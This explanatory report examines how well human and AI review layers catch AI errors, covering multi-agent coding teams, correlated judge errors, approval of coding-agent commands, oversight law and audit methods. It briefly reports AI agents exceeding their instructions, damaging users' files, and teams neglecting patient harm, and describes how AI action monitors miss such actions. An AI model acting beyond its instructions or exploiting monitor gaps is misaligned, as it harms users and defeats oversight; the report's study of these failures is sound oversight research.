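The second task was a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, teams running on Claude Opus 4.1 scored clearly lower on ethics than a single agent, but most other models had smaller gaps. A deployer therefore can't predict a team's behaviour from a test of one agent, or even from the same team's behaviour on another task.

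Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. An AI model read the agents' transcripts and recorded whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed harm to patients, and tried to fix it. Teams running on Mythos Preview did all three less often than single agents. A coder who leaves other modules alone is following instructions, which is usually what the operator wants, but no one on the team was assigned the safety of the whole program.

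The researchers then changed how the teams worked. The table shows the gain in sepsis cases caught compared with the ordinary team, averaged across models, and how much of that gain remains after adjusting for testing, noticing and fixing.

| Arrangement | Gain (points) | Gain after adjustment (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
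| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after adjustment, which suggests that it came from more testing and fixing. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, barely changed those behaviours and probably made each coder more cautious instead. This would explain why the lead and the document worked best together, although even then one model was eight points short on the news task.

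Group chat helped some models, but its average gain could be due to chance. Mutual critique didn't reliably help either, whether the reviewers were separate agents, fellow coders or the manager. This was true even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole program. One plausible reason is that a reviewer can ask for changes to one submission but has no duty to repair the finished product. Likewise, a chat lets agents mention a problem without making any of them responsible for it.

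The adjustment is good evidence for this explanation but not proof. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, and the same behaviours explained much less of the gap on the news task.

### Different models, same mistakes

A company could also combine checkers from different developers, hoping that one will catch what another misses. This helps less than the number of checkers suggests, because they tend to miss the same things, so each new one adds less. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten AI judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Changing the model family or instruction style did not eliminate the shared errors.

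Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether the first sentence in each of 1,000 pairs implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Because the models were often wrong on the same pairs, their nine votes were worth only 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

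The equivalent figure for human annotators was 5.8 votes. That comparison favours people, because the answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, and some of the models' shared errors may be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. The panel also included models as old as GPT-4o.

The broadest recent measurement of shared errors, *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026), covers 38 models and ten sets of test questions. It measures how often two models gave the same wrong answer when at least one of them was wrong, on a scale where 0 means no more often than chance and 1 is the maximum.

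Excess overlap averaged 0.17 for the pairs of models that wrote most alike and 0.09 for the pairs that wrote least alike. The researchers measured similarity by how much smaller two models' texts became when a program compressed them together instead of separately. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore remove about half of the excess overlap, but the researchers compared existing models and didn't test whether a more varied panel catches more errors.

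### People who approve an agent's actions

Even a mediocre AI checker can catch more than a person who has stopped reading the requests they approve. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its agent approve 97% of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off.

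Users also rely less on manual approval as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so some have probably moved from approving each step to watching the work. Others pay less attention. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time.

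Anthropic compared human reviewers to an AI checker. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers didn't know what the study was measuring.

| | AI blocked it | AI allowed it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
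| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Here the AI checker caught most of what the human testers missed, blocking 800 of the 910 commands they approved. Overall, it caught 89% of the commands, while the testers caught 13.6%. Adding the testers as a second check would have helped very little, because they blocked only six of the 116 commands that the AI allowed. Their catch rate also fell with repetition, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the AI's rate stayed flat.

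Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers' own projects were not at risk. Real mistakes can also be subtler than a planted command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The AI checker missed 17% of them, with a plausible range of roughly 9% to 30% because the sample was small. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes systems.

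### What an approval log can prove

An approval rate is almost useless for measuring how carefully a user reviews an agent's requests. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A user who reads everything and rejects only those ten approves 99%. A user who rejects 30 at random approves 97%, and will probably let all ten dangerous requests through.

AI reviewers also approve nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approved about 99% of real requests, yet stopped 90.3% of test actions in which an agent went too far. The reviewer checked only a small part of the agent's work. In an illustrative set of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a restricted environment and needed no approval. The reviewer examined the other 720 and refused seven.

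The records that companies can export from OpenAI's coding agent include who ran a task, when, and with which model, but a log like this can't show whether the person read the approval request. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that users can approve a type of action for a whole session, so one approval may also cover many actions.

Even an attentive user may not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A short command can start a long script, so the log may contain a genuine approval from someone who could not have foreseen the damage.

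People do push back when they can judge what the agent is proposing. Users of Anthropic's agent reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. Some of those plan rejections are surely about taste rather than safety, but the higher rate is much better evidence that somebody read the proposal.

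## When does a human reviewer take an AI system out of a law's reach?

Several laws apply their strictest duties only when software decides alone or is the main basis for a decision. An organisation that adds a human reviewer may therefore have less to test, explain or report, even if the reviewer approves requests without reading them and catches no errors.

| Law | Duties at stake | Test | Status in December 2026 |
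| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation, Article 22 | Limits on automated decisions, and rights to contest them | Is the decision "based solely on automated processing"? | In force |
| EU AI Act, rules for high-risk systems | Testing, human oversight, monitoring, incident reports | Does the system materially influence the decision? | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
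| US 21st Century Cures Act | Regulation as a medical device | Can a clinician independently review the basis of the recommendation? | In force, with guidance revised in January 2026 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit and notice to applicants | Does the tool substantially assist or replace human discretion? | Enforced since July 2023 |

### A credit score that counted as the decision

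Article 22 protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions only when a contract requires them, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result.

Read literally, the article wouldn't apply to a bank whose employee signs every refusal a computer proposes. The EU's Court of Justice considered a similar arrangement in *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method,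 but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its clients made the decisions.

The Court disagreed with SCHUFA about who had decided. It held that a "decision" can include a calculated score, and nobody disputed that software alone had produced this one. The score also affected OQ significantly, because the German court had found that banks refuse applicants with low scores "in almost all cases". Producing a score is therefore itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, and what a bank employee does afterwards does not change that.

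The Court was worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring to OQ, and the bank generally couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information. The shop owner whose website an agent overloaded has a similar problem, because the owner has no dealings with the companies that hold the evidence.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement at the bank didn't matter. That is a fair reading of this case, but the Court set no threshold of human involvement for other cases. The Court relied on the German court's description of how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out.

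Agreement between the bank's decisions and the score is also an imperfect test. Staff who refuse nearly every applicant with a low score may be copying the score, or may have read every file and found good reasons to refuse. An approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully a user reviews an agent's requests for the same reason. A court could learn more from judgements that staff recorded before they saw the score. But the bank holds those records, if they exist, and an applicant like OQ sees only her own refusal.

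In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 to allow solely automated decisions that a contract requires, even if a person could make them instead. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, warned that automation could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention a formality. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), a compromise text that national governments discussed in early 2026 dropped the change. The governments agreed their negotiating position on the wider package in October, as White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, but the European Parliament still had to settle its own.

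### The AI Act looks at influence

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. A system for a listed use is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it doesn't materially influence the outcome of a decision.

The exemption covers narrow procedural tasks, preparation for a human assessment, and improvements to work that a person has already finished. It also covers software that detects departures from earlier decision patterns, as long as the software doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper review. It never covers a listed system that profiles people, so a credit score like OQ's would not qualify.

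This test is better than asking whether a person signed, because a tool that ranks job applicants can heavily influence the outcome even if a recruiter makes the final choice. But the provider applies the test to its own product, and "preparation" can be read broadly. A program that sorts applications by language does clerical work. If it moves the weakest applications to a folder that recruiters rarely open, it makes most of the decision, but a provider might still describe it as sorting.

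Once a system counts as high-risk, adding a reviewer no longer removes duties. Providers have to design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. Deployers have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. They also have to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system makes or helps make a decision about them. The duty to tell people applies even when a human makes the final decision, so it covers many people whom Article 22 leaves out.

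The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. At the strict setting in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment, volunteers accepted 21% of the algorithms' false matches. Two reviewers would both accept about 4.4% of them if their mistakes were independent. The real figure would probably be higher, because a false match between people who look very alike can fool both reviewers.

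Providers must also report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days, or sooner if someone has died. The definition of a serious incident includes harm that a system causes indirectly, so a human decision between the system and the harm doesn't automatically remove the duty to report. (Injuries from AI medical devices mostly fall under separate device rules.) Somebody still has to connect the harm to the system, which is harder if the affected person has only a letter signed by a recruiter.

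There is little evidence on any of this yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* notes, but SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that lawmakers agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* adds that the deal also sets fixed dates for the duty to inform affected people.

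### Software that a clinician could check

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some clinical software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support health professionals' decisions and let them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

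A tool that highlights bleeding on head scans remains a medical device even if a radiologist reads every scan. Software that recommends a drug based on a patient's record and published guidelines can qualify for the exemption if it explains its reasons.

The test concerns what the software lets a clinician do, even if the clinician never does it. A product could link each recommendation to its sources without anyone opening them. Even clinicians who can look things up may not catch an error. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians had their usual reference sources and 20 hours of training, but wrong AI advice still made their diagnoses much worse.

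In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) relaxed its guidance on the exemption. In the 2022 version, the FDA had treated a single, specific recommendation as a reason to regulate software as a device. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements for software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

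That is sensible when there is only one good option, because a padded list would waste the clinician's time. But the software can be wrong that there is only one. In Sekwenz and colleagues' experiment on reporting illegal posts, misleading advice did far more damage as a single recommendation than as part of a set of arguments for and against several options. The participants weren't doctors, but a clinician who sees only one answer also has less to compare.

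Makers of exempt software don't need FDA clearance, and they also don't have to file the injury reports that the agency requires for devices. The FDA therefore loses a source of evidence on whether clinicians catch the software's errors, as the exemption assumes they do.

### How employers used a threshold in New York

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to get an independent bias audit before using certain hiring software, publish a summary of the audit, and notify applicants. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups or gives them high scores.

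The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules define this narrowly, covering a tool only if the employer relies solely on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgement. An employer that bases half of its decision on a score and half on an interview could therefore avoid the audit.

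In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had student investigators check 391 employers for the required documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Many of the other employers may not have used hiring software. Some may have used it and concluded that it fell below the threshold, and some may have broken the law. Employers first decide for themselves whether the law covers them and don't have to publish that decision, so an outsider can't count how many belong in each group.

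The regulator also had trouble finding violations. In a December 2025 audit, New York's State Comptroller reported that the city agency had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The law's threshold depends on how an employer weighs its evidence, so it is difficult to enforce by checking the employer's website.

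### The case for trusting reviewers, and its weak point

There are good reasons to treat reviewed systems more lightly. Physicians in the Kyoto trial improved the AI's drafts considerably, and patients can question, complain about or sue a licensed professional. Regulators also have limited staff, and applying full device rules to every program that helps a doctor would delay useful tools and leave less time for dangerous ones.

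This argument is stronger when reviewers catch more errors. Suppose AI systems make errors in 10% of cases and reviewers add none. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors, people receive errors in 2% of cases, and a regulator should look first at systems without review. If reviewers catch only 15%, people receive errors in 8.5% of cases, and the reviewed systems deserve nearly as much attention. All four laws would treat the two groups of reviewers alike if the software had the same formal role.

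The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions handle personal data. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), it considers it a mistake to assume that a decision can't be automated if a human supervises it. The EDPS argues that if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process becomes equivalent to an automated one. It borrows the term "quasi-automation" for this.

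Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, used from 2017 to estimate whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision about custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool's recommendation. This evidence is suggestive but has the same weakness as the bank's agreement rate, because officers would also often agree with a tool that was usually right.

The EDPS also questions whether reviewers have the authority to disagree. They may hesitate to override a system because they expect blame if it turns out to be right. Reviewers may also never be given the authority. When England's exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades in 2020, about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and the regulator's external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

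As a remedy, the EDPS recommends a presumption of automation. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were acting alone and build in effective oversight. The EDPS offers this as practical advice and expressly avoids interpreting the law. As a legal rule, it would usefully shift the burden of proof to the bank or employer, which would have to produce the override records that an applicant can't get. Careful organisations would also have to spend time and money proving that their reviewers are independent.

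### What reaches the public record

Suppose an AI system marks a chest scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and a year later the patient turns out to have had cancer. US manufacturers have to report when a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, even if a radiologist signed off on the result. But the hospital may record only that the radiologist missed a tumour, and the manufacturer can't report an error that nobody has connected to its product.

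Few of the reports that do reach the FDA concern how people use a device. *More than algorithms* (Lyell and colleagues, 2023) analysed 266 safety events that manufacturers had reported for devices using machine learning. Most (93%) involved a problem with the device, and problems with input data, such as poor images, contributed to 82%. Only 7% involved a problem with how people used the device, but those were about four times as likely to involve harm (relative risk 4.2, confidence interval 2.5 to 7).

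Overall, 16% of the events involved actual harm. On these figures, harm occurred in a little over half of the roughly 19 use problems and about one in eight device problems. Device problems still accounted for most of the harmful events because they were so much more common. The higher rate of harm among use problems may be partly because misuse gets reported only after someone is hurt, whereas a manufacturer can find a faulty image without any injury. "Use problems" also aren't the same as failed reviews, so we can't use the reports to calculate how often reviewers catch errors.

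Company filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission are another public record. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 AI incidents to filings that the company providing or deploying the system made before and after each incident. They checked whether the risk factors section, where companies warn investors about what could go wrong, mentioned the same type of risk as the incident.

| Risk type disclosed before the incident? | In the next filing? | Incidents | Share |
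| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents therefore belonged to a type of risk that the company didn't disclose before or after the incident. Of the 1,049 incidents whose risk type was missing beforehand, only 99 (9%) led to a filing that included it. The companies reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents themselves.

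The test was lenient, because a company could pass it without mentioning the incident. Nearly half of the valid matches relied on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. But the result depends on how finely the researchers divided risks. The share that companies never disclosed falls to 42% with seven broad categories instead of 24 types, and to 26% if a warning about any AI harm counts.

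Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. US law requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. A wrongly refused claim or job application may seriously harm one person without affecting the share price, particularly if that person never learns that AI was involved.

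Researchers can't use these filings to compare AI systems with and without human reviewers, because the companies didn't have to describe who approved what and the analysis doesn't divide the disclosures that way. The AI Act may not fill this gap either, since Allmendinger and colleagues point out that its serious-incident reports go to authorities and not to the public.

### Blame for disagreeing with the AI

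The EDPS's point about fear of blame has some experimental support. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 people to act as jurors in imaginary malpractice cases, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). In one case a radiologist missed a brain bleed that caused permanent damage, and in the other a lung cancer that killed the patient.

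In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios article, Bettelheim (2026) reports that when the AI flagged the problem and the radiologist disagreed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient in the first case and 78.7% in the second. Both figures were higher than when the AI also missed the problem. Bernstein thinks that missing something AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

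Jurors may be right to take the flag into account, since it warned the radiologist. But only a mistaken override can lead to this kind of lawsuit. Suppose an AI system flags 100 scans and only five of the patients are ill. A radiologist who dismisses all 95 false alarms and one real case has judged 99 scans correctly, but can be sued in this way over the other one. Ordering further tests for all 100 patients is legally safer, although 95 don't need them. Bernstein calls this kind of overcorrection defensive medicine.

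It would also distort the records that overseers use. Doctors would override the AI less often to protect themselves, and a hospital might take the lower override rate as a sign that the AI had improved. Agreeing is also safer for the doctor when the AI finds nothing, so the same pressure could discourage a second look at scans it marks as clear.

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is specific to American juries or also holds in Germany, where independent, court-appointed medical experts have much more influence. They asked 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a different one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its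 advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have done the same.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults | German adults | German physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | Accepted | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Rejected | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard | Accepted | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard | Rejected | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

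(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, evidently a misprint.)

Comparing results for the same dose separates the effect of the AI from the effect of the treatment. Every group of participants found the same dose more reasonable when the AI had recommended it. The difference was statistically significant at both doses for US adults, only at the non-standard dose for German physicians, and only at the standard dose for German adults.

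The effects were modest, and the average rating was above the midpoint in all 12 cells, so participants mostly found the doctor's choice defensible. Survey ratings also may not match how a court would rule. But German physicians, who would advise the court in a real case, seem to give the AI's opinion some independent weight.

If lenders and other organisations face similar pressure, their staff may agree with the system for fear of blame. Under the EU's SCHUFA ruling, however, agreement in almost all cases is a reason to treat the system's output as the decision.

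Reading a scan twice may protect doctors from liability better than agreement does. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* describes a follow-up with 282 participants. Nearly 75% of mock jurors found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist read it twice and made the same mistake. Jurors were apparently rewarding visible effort, so a hospital could adopt double reading for legal reasons without catching more errors. But if the first reading comes before the AI's result, the hospital also gets a record of the doctor's independent judgment.

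Real cases may turn out differently, and there are few to learn from. KevinMD's *Why AI has outpaced medical malpractice law* (2026) reports that the head of the largest physician-owned malpractice insurer in the US has seen almost no AI-related lawsuits. *Docs want legal shield from AI errors* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association nonetheless called in November 2026 for laws to shield doctors from liability when AI products injure patients.

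Shielding doctors from liability could make them more willing to override the AI, but it could also give them less reason to check it. The effect would depend largely on whether the shield covered a doctor who accepted bad advice, one who rejected good advice, or both. It could also leave injured patients with nobody to sue unless the law made vendors responsible. The association wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. Fewer mock jurors ruled against the radiologist when they knew the AI's error rate, so doctors have a personal interest in getting that figure published.

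## How can an overseer measure what a layer missed?

A published error rate for a model doesn't show how many errors reach patients or claimants. To learn that, an overseer has to look for errors among the outputs that reviewers let through. Most methods for doing this come from fields that faced the same problem before AI, such as medical screening and airport security.

### Comparing the draft with the final version

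The most direct method is to have independent experts check both the AI's unedited output and the version that took effect against a reliable record of the truth. They list the errors in each version, ideally without knowing which is which, and somebody then matches the two lists.

Suppose the experts find 40 errors in a set of AI drafts. The reviewers remove 30 of them but introduce six new ones, so the signed versions contain 16. The catch rate is 30 out of 40, or 75%. An overseer who compared only the totals, 40 before and 16 after, would calculate a 60% reduction and wouldn't know that the reviewers had added errors.

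Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 medical notes through two layers. Speech recognition software turned each doctor's dictation into text, a professional transcriptionist edited it, and the doctor then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each recording and compared every version with it.

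| Version | All errors | Clinically significant errors | Notes with a clinically significant error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software's text | 8,161 | 468 | 64% |
| After the transcriptionist | 461 | 41 | 15% |
| Signed by the doctor | 328 | 21 | 8% |

Transcriptionists cut the number of clinically significant errors by 91%, and doctors then cut the rest by about half. These are net reductions, so the true catch rates could be higher if either group also added errors. In one case that both layers missed, the doctor had dictated a dose of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, every four hours as needed, but the signed note left out "as needed".

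Establishing the truth takes the most work. For each note, a student played the recording repeatedly at different speeds and checked unclear passages against the medical record. Storing drafts and recordings takes much less work, but a hospital that deletes them can't use this method.

Experts can sometimes tell how a document was produced even when its source is hidden from them. When Takayama and colleagues asked the experts in the Kyoto trial to guess how each document had been produced, the experts recognised 76% of the discharge summaries that physicians had written alone and 60% of the edited AI drafts. Random guesses among the three possibilities would be right about a third of the time. An expert's opinion of AI could therefore have affected some scores.

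The result also depends on what counts as an error. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 565 notes from three AI note-taking products. One AI model proposed errors, and then the same model and one from another company tried to refute them. By this strict standard, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one error. When given a lenient instruction instead, one of the checking models accepted 79.0% of the proposed errors, up from 9.3%. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the notes in the test had an error.

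A physician among the researchers agreed with the strict process on 20 of 21 errors it had confirmed, but thought that all nine of the rejected ones in the sample were real failures too. A strict standard can therefore produce a reliable list of errors and still undercount them. The catch rate may also change with the standard, since reviewers probably correct blatant errors more often than debatable ones. An overseer comparing two hospitals, or two years, needs to use the same instructions and similar judges for both.

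Recording the type of error also helps, because reviewers catch some types much more often than others. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, the protocol for a study of AI-written discharge documents, sorts errors into seven categories, including omissions, hallucinations and contradictions. But the treating physician fills in the form, so it will leave out any error the physician overlooked.

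### Random audits of what nobody flagged

Experts can't reread everything, but they can get a good estimate of what a layer missed from a random sample. Suppose an AI system screens 10,000 posts, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 1,500 posts, 600 of them harmful. Auditors check every flagged post and a random 2% of the other 8,500, or 170 posts. Eight of those 170 are harmful.

The AI flagged 600 harmful posts, and the auditors found eight more in a 2% sample of the posts it didn't flag. Each sampled post represents 50 unflagged posts, so the AI missed about 400 harmful posts and detected 600 out of about 1,000, or about 60%. Dividing 600 by the 608 known harmful posts would give 98.7%, which is too high because it counts only the missed posts that were in the sample.

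In general, if *F* flagged cases are harmful, *U* cases are unflagged, and auditors find *m* harmful cases in a random sample of *s* unflagged ones:

detection rate = *F* / (*F* + *U* × *m*/*s*)

Statisticians call the mistake in the first calculation verification bias. It results from the selective labels problem, because the AI's flag affected which cases got checked. Begg and Greenes developed the correction for medical tests (Cronin and Vickers, 2008, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*). The bias has often gone unnoticed in medical research. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

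The same method can measure what human reviewers miss, with "corrected by the reviewer" in place of "flagged by the AI". At the two imaginary hospitals with identical correction logs, rechecking a random 2% of the unchanged drafts would find about 20 errors at the worse hospital and probably none or one at the better hospital.

The estimate's main weakness is that it depends on very few cases. With eight harmful posts among the 170 checked, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 44% to 77%. Checking 10% of the unflagged posts would narrow it to roughly 53% to 68%, but at five minutes per post, that would take 71 hours instead of 14.

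Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected detection rate can be unstable when a sample contains few or no missed cases. In their example, 40 of 400 patients with normal scans have a biopsy. The corrected rate is 77% if two of them have cancer, 87% if one does, and 100% if none do. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected rate of 100% because its sample contained no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the rate to 70%.

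The calculation also assumes that the unflagged cases to be checked are chosen at random. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that the results become biased if other information about the patient affects the choice. Suppose moderators picked the 170 posts that worried them most and found 30 harmful ones. Reweighting would then give an estimate of 1,500 missed posts, when there are only 400.

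*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* notes that it may be unethical to give every patient the definitive test. Nobody should have a biopsy just to complete a dataset. Auditors can reread a post or a discharge summary without that kind of risk, though they still need permission to read private records.

### Planted errors

An overseer can also plant known errors in the work and count how many the reviewers catch. Suppose reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, along with 140 real ones. If they also catch 70% of the real errors, there were 140 / 0.7 = 200 of them, and 60 got through.

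This estimate is accurate only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If reviewers caught only half of the real errors, there were 280 and they missed 140, more than twice the estimate.

Because airport security officers rarely see a real bomb, many airports test them with software that projects a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb onto the scan of a passenger's bag. Regulators in many countries require this. At many airports in the European Union, an officer who finds too few of the projected threats has to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

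Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, studied one European airport, where officers found 88% of the projected threats. Fifty-one of the officers rated a sample of 600 images and judged about a third of the airport's projected threats to be unrealistic. Some objects seemed to pass through others, and some scenes were implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were much more common when the software projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%).

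Unrealistic threats are probably easier to find, so the 88% is likely too high for real ones. The scores are still useful for comparing officers, because those who find more projected threats also do better on a separate certification test.

Planting errors also changes how people work. Airports do it partly for this reason, because officers find more threats when threats are less rare and feedback is regular. That is good for safety, but the measured catch rate may apply only while the planting continues.

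Someone should confirm that a planted error is really an error before using it. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) tested whether unsupported diagnoses planted in medical records carried over into AI-written summaries. A clinician who reviewed 24 of the planted diagnoses considered only 14 genuine errors and thought most of the others were reasonable given the record. Seven of the 14 carried over into the summaries. If these diagnoses were used to test human reviewers, a doctor who sensibly left one of the other ten alone would get a lower score.

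*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a procedure that would help an overseer measure what reviewers miss. The overseer works out the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy, and introduces a single known error into another copy. Some reviewers get a neutral request to review it, and others are explicitly told to look for mistakes. If only the second group finds the error, the reviewers can catch it but don't normally look.

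Planting errors is riskier in medicine than in airport screening, where the software can tell the officer that a threat was fake before the passenger leaves with the bag. A false allergy planted in a real patient's letter could affect treatment if the doctor believes it. Software could remove it when the doctor signs, but by then the doctor may have changed a prescription, and the removal could fail.

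A hospital can use fictional patients or copies of closed cases instead. Reviewing 100 of these cases at five minutes each would take doctors more than eight hours. The doctors also wouldn't remember treating these patients, and memory may be how they catch many invented treatments, so the test could underestimate their catch rate for some errors. It could also overestimate the rate if the doctors realise they are being tested and read more carefully.

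### Two independent searches

If two people search the same documents separately, an overseer can use the overlap between their lists to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 60 errors, the other finds 50, and 40 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 40 of the first one's 60, or two-thirds. If the second reviewer found two-thirds of all errors, the total is 50 / (2/3) = 75. Together they found 70, which leaves about five that neither found.

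There is a shortcut for the number that both missed:

missed by both = (found only by the first × found only by the second) / found by both

Here that is 20 × 10 / 40 = 5. Nobody needs to know the true number of errors in advance, but two people have to read every document in full without talking to each other.

Zhou and colleagues' two annotators together found 329 errors in a subset of 33 notes. Both annotators found 171 of these, and only one found each of the other 158. The shortcut gives an estimate of at most about 36 errors that both missed, however the 158 divide between the annotators. Most of the errors that only one annotator found were minor changes to ordinary words, and 32 involved clinical information.

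The estimate will be too low if the reviewers have the same blind spots. Suppose the documents in the first example contain another 30 errors that neither reviewer can recognise, such as wrong expansions of abbreviations. The two lists stay the same, so the estimate is still five missed errors, but the true number is 35. The estimate will also be too low if both reviewers can recognise the errors but the ones that are hard for one to spot are usually hard for the other.

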